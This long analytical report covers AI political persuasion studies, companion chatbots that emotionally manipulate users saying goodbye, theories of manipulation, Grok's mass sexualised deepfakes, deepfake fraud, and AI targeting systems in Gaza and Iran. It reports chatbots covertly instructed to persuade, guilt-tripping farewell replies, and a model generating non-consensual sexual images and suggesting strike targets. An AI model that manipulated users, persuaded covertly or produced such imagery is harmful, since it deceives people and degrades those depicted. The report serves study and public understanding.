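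Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models talk with 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles about real elections and argue for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* notes that a model became much less persuasive when the researchers forbade it to use factual claims. The chatbots were also less accurate when they argued for right-wing candidates, which Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, single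 out as a concern.

Until 2026 it was unclear whether a machine could persuade people better than a skilled human could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another test, they raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

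The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

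Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The average shift produced by the models had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that produced by the human persuaders from 7.3 to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

### From the experiment to a campaign

Participants in these studies had agreed, for pay, to discuss politics with a stranger. Nature Asia (2025) points out that those in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, the persuader must first get the conversation. In simplified form, the average change of opinion in a population is

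Δ = *r* × *e* × *d*

where *r* is the share of people who have the conversation, *e* is its effect on them and *d* is the fraction that lasts until it matters. The experiments mainly measure *e*. Suppose that a conversation wins over 21 people in every 100, that 40% of the effect survives until election day, and that one voter in 100 has such a conversation. The campaign then gains about 84 votes per 100,000 voters. A rival with the same software could cancel even that.

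Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also measured *r*, in a field test published in November 2026 as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters who used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot, for some of the users, to argue against each user's own view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A separate group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a proposal of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would produce a swing of 21 percentage points and the covert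 persuasion a swing of 1 point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The AI had few chances to persuade users covertly. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, although the researchers had chosen a topic close to everyday worries about money and work. They had also added news stories and suggested questions to the service to draw people towards it. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than fifteen minutes of argument, and even among people whom the instruction caused to receive at least one persuasive message, the estimated effect was only 0.068.

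An operator who wants more influence has to push harder, and people notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, and newspapers reported it within days. Users in the field test found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less inclined to keep using it.

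The test doesn't rule out stronger effects. Its participants knew they were in a study, and Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade. They also note that an effect as small as the one they found could decide a close election. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), from the group behind the *Science* study, reported that a model's effect on people's attitudes didn't predict its effect on their actions.

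### Chatbots that won't let users leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Users come to talk, which gives the chatbot a ready opportunity to influence them, and the apps' makers generally earn more the longer people stay.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined what six such apps do when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user. After the companion had answered four messages, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. More than a third contained some form of emotional manipulation. Some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, others suggested that the user was abandoning the chatbot, and others carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. A few described the character physically holding the user back. One app, Flourish,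 produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the extra messages were presumably complaints. The same tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so they may not even be good for business.

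The audit can't show that any company planned this. Users create the characters on several of the apps, and a model may have learned clinginess from human dialogue. But a company that tracks how long people stay can still find out that clingy characters keep them longer, and leave those characters as they are.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The Reddit comments and the farewell messages both look manipulative, while an openly labelled chatbot that argues for a policy with true facts doesn't, at least at first sight. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, but each has problems with at least one of these three cases.

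Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator exploits weaknesses in how people decide without their knowledge, so the decision is no longer fully theirs. This fits the Reddit experiment, where the posters didn't know that they were dealing with a machine, that they had been profiled or that the life story they read was invented. By the same definition, the labelled chatbot was not manipulative. The farewell messages are harder to fit, because a guilt trip happens openly, and people can recognise one and still give in to it. One could reply that the company's motive stays hidden, but many users know that the app wants them to stay, and participants in the farewell experiments often recognised the manipulation.

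A second account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. In the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's version, influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. This fits a message that uses curiosity to keep people there before they have thought about whether to stay. It fits the Reddit case less well, because the posters read an argument and weighed it. Those who gave extra weight to a rape survivor's view of sexual violence were reasoning sensibly, but from false evidence.

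On this account, the labelled chatbot may also be manipulative. The models that beat the debaters made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. Nobody can examine claims that quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues think people may simply take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, even a stream of true statements could persuade people by bypassing their judgment while appearing to appeal to it.

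The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that ought to govern them, such as that beliefs should be true and that guilt should be a response to having done something wrong. This explains what is wrong in both easy cases. The Reddit personas gave people false beliefs about who was speaking, and the farewells are meant to make people feel guilty for closing an app. Honest appeals to emotion are not manipulative on this account. A charity can make donors sad about a real famine, for example, because sadness fits the facts. The labelled chatbot is not manipulative either, as long as the facts it selects give a fair picture. If it mentions only the studies that favour its side, it may leave people with a false overall belief even when every sentence is true.

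Noggle's account depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, and he judges the faults by the manipulator's own standards. With software, it may be hard to find anyone who had such an aim. If an AI companion learned to be clingy from other people's dialogue and no employee asked for it, nobody tried to make the user feel misplaced guilt.

Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022) argues that people manipulate when they want someone to think or do something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. They need not intend to deceive anyone or hide anything. On this view, a company that keeps the farewell messages because they lengthen sessions is manipulating its users, whoever or whatever wrote the messages. The Zurich researchers checked their comments for harm, but an account's claim to be a rape survivor was included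 to win the argument and gave the reader no genuine reason to change their mind.

His account also explains why the labelled chatbot is hard to judge from a transcript. Two chatbots might give the same ten facts, but one operator chose them because they bear on the question, while the other let software pick whatever had the highest predicted effect, as in the formula for *V*. Only the second chatbot is manipulative on Klenk's view. When there are no good arguments left, it can move on to bad ones, because its software selects only for effect. That matches the measured pattern, in which the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

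Critics usually object that this account covers too much. A barrister chooses arguments because they work on juries, and few people would call that manipulation. But the jury knows whose side the barrister is on, the other side gets to answer, and a judge can stop a false claim. All of this protects the jury from an advocate's indifference. The Reddit posters had no such protection because they didn't know they were facing an advocate.

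Klenk's question is therefore the most useful one to start with when judging software, because an investigator can answer it from an operator's instructions and training targets without having to know what anyone was thinking. Hiding the influence makes the wrong worse because it takes away people's chance to defend themselves. The European Union's ban on certain manipulative systems has to make similar distinctions in legal terms.

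### Whether advertising has always done this

Long before chatbots, advertisers profiled their customers, tested slogans and sold deodorant by making people ashamed of themselves. Political parties send canvassers door to door with scripts. Velez and colleagues liken the measured effect of their eight weeks of covert persuasion to that of campaign advertisements. If a society tolerates all this, it may seem odd to object when a machine does the same thing no more effectively.

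Part of the objection is right. Persuasion by AI isn't wrong in itself, and can do good. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. On Noggle's account, an advertisement that works by creating baseless shame is manipulative whoever made it. The long history of advertising therefore shows only that people have tolerated a lot of manipulation, and they may not like it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in the United States and Britain, found that people thought worse of a campaign's outreach when it aimed to persuade them, and also when an AI delivered it.

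Advertising does have some safeguards that covert AI persuasion lacks. People can usually recognize an advertisement, so they discount it. Everyone sees the same poster, and a rival or a journalist can answer it. A chatbot can privately tell each of a million people something different. Outsiders could partly make up for this by regularly asking a commercial chatbot the same questions and watching for changes in its answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. They can't do that with a persona that talks only to its targets.

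Human persuaders also get tired, cost money and may refuse to lie. Models sometimes refuse too. Claude wouldn't name real people as militants for the Russian operator in the Central African Republic, who then tried attributing the claims to anonymous sources. But after a refusal, an operator can reword the request or switch to another model, without having to find and train new staff.

Advertising is not a precedent for the Reddit personas. If a drug company sent actors into a support group to pose as rape survivors and recommend its product, it would cause a scandal, and the fact that companies have always advertised would not excuse it.

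## Faked faces, voices and bodies

The rape survivor in the Reddit experiment didn't exist, so inventing her wronged only her readers. A fake of a real person can also wrong that person, even if nobody believes it. Making such a fake no longer takes skill or patience.

### A likeness from one photograph

Most image generators are diffusion models. Engineers build one by adding random noise to millions of captioned pictures and training a neural network to remove it step by step. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a written request. If it is also given a photograph of someone, it can keep the face and generate the rest. A "nudified" picture of a woman therefore does not show her real body, because the software has generated a plausible one from patterns in other people's pictures.

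Many voice-cloning systems use two networks. One turns a recording into a list of numbers that captures how the speaker sounds, much like a face embedding, and the other reads out any text in a matching voice. VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2023, had a slightly different design and needed three seconds of speech to clone a voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a clone and a recording of the real person were the same speaker about 80% of the time. They recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

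The first deepfakes, around 2017, required hundreds of pictures of the target and someone who could train a network on them. Developers now do the expensive training once, and anyone can use the resulting model. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a typical undressing site, where the first few images are free, registration takes an email address, and an ordinary portrait is enough.

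### The Grok case

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own account on the social network X, where users can address it in public and it replies in public. From spring 2025 they could ask it to edit pictures, and by May some were getting it to undress women. The fullest account of what followed is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In July xAI installed a model that was better at preserving the original face. Just before Christmas, X put an "Edit Image" button on pictures across the site, including other people's.

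On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. A woman who had posted an ordinary photo could find an undressed version in the replies, where her followers could also see it.

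The *Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge the content, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample were sexualised, which implies about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from that period. The Center's estimate is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

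The widely repeated figure of 23,000 images of children comes from the same sample. The Center found 101 among 20,000 images and scaled that up to 4.6 million, which gives about 23,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the number is a central estimate. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the Center's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear, so not all of the images would meet a legal definition of abuse material. In a separate sample, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes them whatever they were wearing, so it doesn't contradict the Center's 0.5%.

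None of these counts could establish whether the people shown had consented. Some pictures probably showed invented people, or users who wanted to see themselves in a bikini. But even if nine in ten of the *Times*'s 1.8 million pictures were harmless for these reasons, that would leave 180,000 that weren't. By comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual fakes of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

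X and xAI say their response began on 28 December, when Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. The first technical limits came on 8 January, when the companies restricted the account's image generation to paying users. xAI says it also blocked the account from making sexualised fakes of identifiable people. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also promised to block such pictures more broadly, but only in places where they are illegal.

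xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its block to the separate Grok app and website on 14 January. Eight days later Conger and colleagues reported that both still let users make sexual content in private. In March X said that violations had fallen by about half, without saying from what number. In June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

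The companies could have foreseen this. In its privacy assessment, xAI mentioned fake pictures for blackmail, but it rated the occasional sexual deepfake a low risk and never considered that large numbers of users might ask for them. It also didn't assess the public account separately, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach an existing service. The commissioner objected that the account published every picture to everyone in the thread. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

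Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored it within about three weeks, after the company promised changes. Other regulators have moved more slowly:

| Regulator | What it is examining | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Use of people's images without consent | Found both companies in breach in June 2026; matter unresolved |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | X's duties to protect users from illegal content | Still gathering evidence in October 2026; no provisional finding |
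| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok | Opened 26 January 2026; undecided in early December |

The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that users, not they, are responsible for the pictures. He answered that they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He also asked them to suspend the image generator until they could show that its safeguards worked, and they declined. His office has since called for the power to fine companies and give them orders.

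Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it has set aside the child-protection part of its investigation for now to speed up the rest (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can't pursue the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because British law doesn't cover that (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The European case may depend on paperwork (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in any of the three annual reports X has filed on the risks of its service. Victims have also sued, alleging that Grok made naked images from their childhood photos (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, 2026).

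### What it does to the people shown

In 2018 a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread on phones across India. She later wrote that it had made her physically ill and that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. This is one person's testimony, but activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe described the same retreat from public life, which they blamed on surveillance.

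Sexual deepfakes are a fairly common threat to women in politics. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament, and four men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. The "associated with" cases include 22 members for whom a site had set up a page with their portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool. Such a page invites visitors to make a fake but doesn't prove that anyone did.

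When fake nudes depict children, the makers are often classmates. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew somebody who had been targeted, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. UNICEF estimated in February 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had been victims in the previous year. Both figures rely on self-reports, which miss children who never learn that a picture exists. Schools have sometimes made things worse. The Associated Press reported that a Louisiana middle school expelled a 13-year-old girl after she hit a boy whom she accused of showing around a fake nude of her.

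### Fraud with a familiar face

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. He suspected fraud, but then he joined a video call with the officer and several colleagues, all of them faked, and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about US$25 million). Police thought the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public footage, since the fake colleagues gave orders and hardly conversed.

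The call persuaded him because seeing someone's face used to be a good check on a suspicious email. Other checks still work. When somebody imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive that July, the manager on the line asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

Nobody has a good figure for how much money people lose to fraud because of AI. For 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of about $21 billion, of which about $893 million, or 4%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. Those complaints can include scams with no faked face or voice, such as ones where a chatbot wrote the messages. They leave out scams where the victim never noticed the AI. And some of the scams they do include might have succeeded without it.

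Fakes of famous people reach far more victims than a staged meeting can. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared on European screens billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some showed AI-generated versions of public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. The Commission gave no total for losses, and Meta can still contest the finding.

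### Politicians who never said it

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November, though voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. A magician had made the recording for $150. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted ordering the call and said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

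The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary wasn't a real election, because the national party had refused to recognise it. Nobody has shown that the call kept many people at home, and Biden won easily.

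By the midterms of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary tool for producing campaign ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports that this spending, as counted by Poynter, was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90% of the ads. The total is a poor measure of deception because it includes both a synthetic street scene that replaces stock footage and a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% didn't disclose it. The sample omits videos that nobody recognised as AI, so the true share without disclosure is probably higher.

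### Whether a labelled fake still wrongs anyone

A fake picture can do harm even when it deceives no one. The Grok pictures fooled hardly anyone, since the request to make them often appeared in the same thread. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, users had Grok put a bikini on the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration officer had just killed in Minneapolis, and a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. Nobody could have taken either for a real photograph. The point was to degrade the women, and labeling the pictures as fake would not have made them less degrading.

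Using someone's likeness without consent is a separate wrong, even if the result isn't insulting. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter argues that a deepfake wrongs people when it shows them in ways they would not agree to, because a person's face and voice are closely tied to who they are. The Canadian commissioner reached a similar conclusion in law. He held that a fake that appears to be about a particular woman is her personal information even though its content is false, and that someone who posts a holiday photo doesn't expect a stranger to make pornography from it.

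It is harder to explain what is wrong with a fake that its maker never shows to anyone. In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), Carl Öhman pointed out that most people tolerate private sexual fantasies about real acquaintances, and asked what makes a private deepfake different. He answered that deepfake pornography, as a practice, helps keep women subordinate, which a single case doesn't reveal. I find a simpler difference more convincing, which is that a file, unlike a fantasy, can leak, and the woman shown bears that risk without having had any say.

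Warning labels also do not always stop deepfakes from influencing people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake video of a person confessing to a crime. Many who read and believed a warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt.

Political satire still needs some room. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video of a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saying of a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". He had said those words to a reporter, but not on camera, and a small label disclosed that the video was made with AI. The label and the real quotation make this far milder than the New Hampshire call. But the software generated his expression and tone. Cartoonists invent expressions too, but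 this video looks like a real recording, so viewers will remember a smirk that never happened.

Fakes can harm people who don't appear in them, by making real recordings easier to deny. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit was AI-generated. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation regained some support if people had read about it, but not if they had seen it on video. Those experiments came before convincing synthetic video was common, so denials of video evidence may work better today.

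### Blocking, marking and removing

Sexual fakes do harm as soon as they exist, so the best place to stop them is the generator. The Grok case suggests that even late and clumsy limits help. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from over half around New Year to about 10% by mid-January, although it's unclear how much of the drop came from the filter and how much from charging users. But developers add such limits only if they want to or have to, and anyone can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computer and remove its filters.

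Provenance marking tells people where a file came from, but it doesn't remove fakes. Some generators attach a signed record of a file's origin, under a standard called C2PA, and others hide a watermark in the pixels or the sound. Taking a screenshot removes the signed record, and platforms often discard it. When the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Swindlers will use tools that leave no mark, and marking doesn't help a girl whose classmates already know that the picture of her is fake. Marking may be most useful on genuine recordings, because a witness whose camera signs its footage can answer a politician who calls it a deepfake.

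Removal on notice comes last, after people have seen the picture and perhaps copied it. Shultz and colleagues note that platforms in the United States and Britain must now take down intimate fakes within 48 hours, while the European Union sets no fixed deadline. Everywhere, the victim usually has to find the picture first. By early March 2026, reports from Canadian users had led X to remove 126 posts, while Grok had made millions of fakes worldwide. Platforms can do better by storing a digital fingerprint of each known picture and rejecting new copies, but somebody must first report the picture.

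Most undressing sites are small, often offshore, and ignore complaints. They still need hosting, payments and search traffic, so Shultz and colleagues propose putting duties on the companies that provide these services. MrDeepfakes survived seven years of bad publicity, then closed for good in May 2025 after a service provider it depended on stopped working with it.

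## Software that proposes whom and what to bomb

The police platform in Xinjiang sent officials the names of people to investigate. Armies now use similar software to pick people and buildings to bomb. A target recommendation system joins records, labels or scores what it finds in them, and proposes targets, but a human still has to approve each attack. Some weapons need no such approval. Most of what outsiders know about target recommendation systems comes from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

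### From intelligence to a strike

An army begins by collecting intelligence, such as intercepted calls, phone locations, drone video, satellite pictures and informers' reports. Analysts or software then label what it shows, for example identifying a building as a barracks or a man as a fighter. Software may also give each person in the material a score. Planners rank the likely targets by importance, match each one with a weapon and estimate how many civilians the weapon will kill. A commander, often advised by a lawyer, approves or refuses the attack. Afterwards, analysts study new pictures to see what the bomb destroyed and judge whether to attack again.

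An early mistake is hard to catch because each step relies on the one before. A commander who reads "naval headquarters" next to a pair of coordinates may ask whether the bomb is too big, but has little reason to ask whether the building is a school.

AI can introduce mistakes at the first step, intelligence analysis. In September 2026 CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship had turned out to be false. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, warns that language models can make a false analysis sound persuasive, so commanders and analysts are more likely to accept it.

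### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

The Israeli military has spoken openly about the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. A former intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation called it "a mass assassination factory".

Lavender proposes people to bomb. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes the system based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known militants to find people who resembled them.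 Being in a WhatsApp group with a militant raised a person's score. So did changing phones or addresses often, which many civilians also do in a war that drives most people from their homes.

Everyone above a threshold became a suspect. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names, but one officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had a real link to Hamas. Abraham reported that the army then let officers adopt the list without asking why the software had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure the target was male. Because the armed groups have no women fighters, this check could detect an error only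 when the target was a woman.

A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked men marked as targets and alerted officers when they came home. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," one officer said. For junior militants, the army preferred unguided bombs, which are cheap and can bring down a whole building. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

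The army reportedly estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had fled. If half the neighbours had left, the army counted five people in a house where ten had lived. But families usually leave or stay together, so that house was more likely to hold ten people or none, or thirty if relatives had taken refuge there. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel uses in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

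### The Israeli military's answer

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024) gives the military's full reply. The military called some of the claims baseless and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its orders and of international law. It said it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people it may attack. It also said analysts must check independently that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own further restrictions.

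The military also said that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each target, using the information they have at the time, and do not attack if the harm would be excessive. It said that they choose a weapon to suit the target and its surroundings, that unguided bombs are standard in developed armies, and that its aircraft can drop them precisely. It accused Hamas of fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and of using civilians as human shields. It said it investigates exceptional incidents, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

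*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. But two later pieces of evidence fit the officers' account better than the denial. The *Guardian* found video of a February 2023 talk in which a colonel in Unit 8200 described software that starts from known members of a group and looks for the rest by ranking other people on how closely they resemble them. He was talking about the fighting of 2021, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported, from military records and more than 100 interviews, that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, and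 said they were lawful.

There is therefore strong evidence that Israel had software to rank people as suspected militants and accepted more civilian deaths than before. It is less certain how carefully a typical officer checked a name, because the six officers are still the main public source.

### What a 90% success rate leaves open

If 10% of all 37,000 names on the list were wrong, the army had marked 3,700 men by mistake. Checking every name at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in less than three days.

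The sample was small, so the margin of error was wide. If it had 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true share of correct names between about 87% and 93%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 wrong names.

The same software's false alarm rate would sound far better, because 3,700 wrong names in Gaza's population of about 2.2 million would be only about one civilian in 600.

What the checkers counted as correct also matters. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so a man could work for Hamas without being a fighter. The officers told Abraham that the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, and that Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had his old phone. If the checkers asked only whether a man had ties to Hamas, marking a civil defence worker would have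 counted as correct. If the army later lowered the threshold to get more names, the share of correct ones probably fell.

Even a perfect list wouldn't ensure that the bomb killed the man on it. The officers said that hours could pass between an alert from "Where's Daddy?" and the attack, and that the target had sometimes gone out again by then. Suppose 90% of marked men are militants and one in five has left home before the bomb falls. Then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the strikes hit a militant. The other 28% can kill only the family and neighbours of a man who has left, or a man marked by mistake and the people around him.

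The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites a United Nations count of at least 64,656 Palestinians killed in the war, more than 18,000 of them children. The total includes fighters, and nobody has published how many people died in attacks on targets that the Gospel or Lavender proposed.

### Maven and Claude in Iran

The American system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone video. Google built the early version but left in 2018 because its employees objected, and Palantir took over (Defense One, 2026). The Maven Smart System now covers most of the chain. It combines more than 179 streams of data, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes officers using it to plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, in minutes instead of hours or days. *AI Plays Major Role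 in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

Claude, whose developer Anthropic has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, runs inside the system. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but officials told The New York Times (2026) that it doesn't directly create targets and instead helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because if officers approve nearly every point of interest, the model has in practice chosen the targets rather than only helped with the search. Neither account gives the share that officers reject.

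The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, including the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. That is one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many officers work at once, so each target may get longer than that. But with five times as many proposals, the military needs five times as many people to check them or must spend less time on each, and Manson said that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, September 2026) reports that critics made the same complaint at a hearing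 in Washington.

The pace has not brought victory. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the software produces as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for success.

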